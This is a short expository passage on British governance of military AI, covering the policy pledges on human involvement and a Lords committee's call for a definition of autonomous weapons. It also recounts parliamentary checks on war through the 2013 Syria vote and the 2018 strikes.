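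Britain also governs military AI mainly through policies that ministers can change. The government says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop them, and it promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI. That phrase is close to the American one and no more precise. In its December 2023 report *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, arguing that a definition could distract from or hinder international talks.

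British legislators can be a stronger check on war itself. In August 2013 the House of Commons voted 285–272 against military action in Syria, and the prime minister, David Cameron, gave up his plan to join American air strikes. But the vote was customary and not required by law. In April 2018 his successor, Theresa May, joined the United States and France in bombing Syrian chemical weapons sites while Parliament was in recess. Two days later she told the Commons that the government had needed to act quickly.
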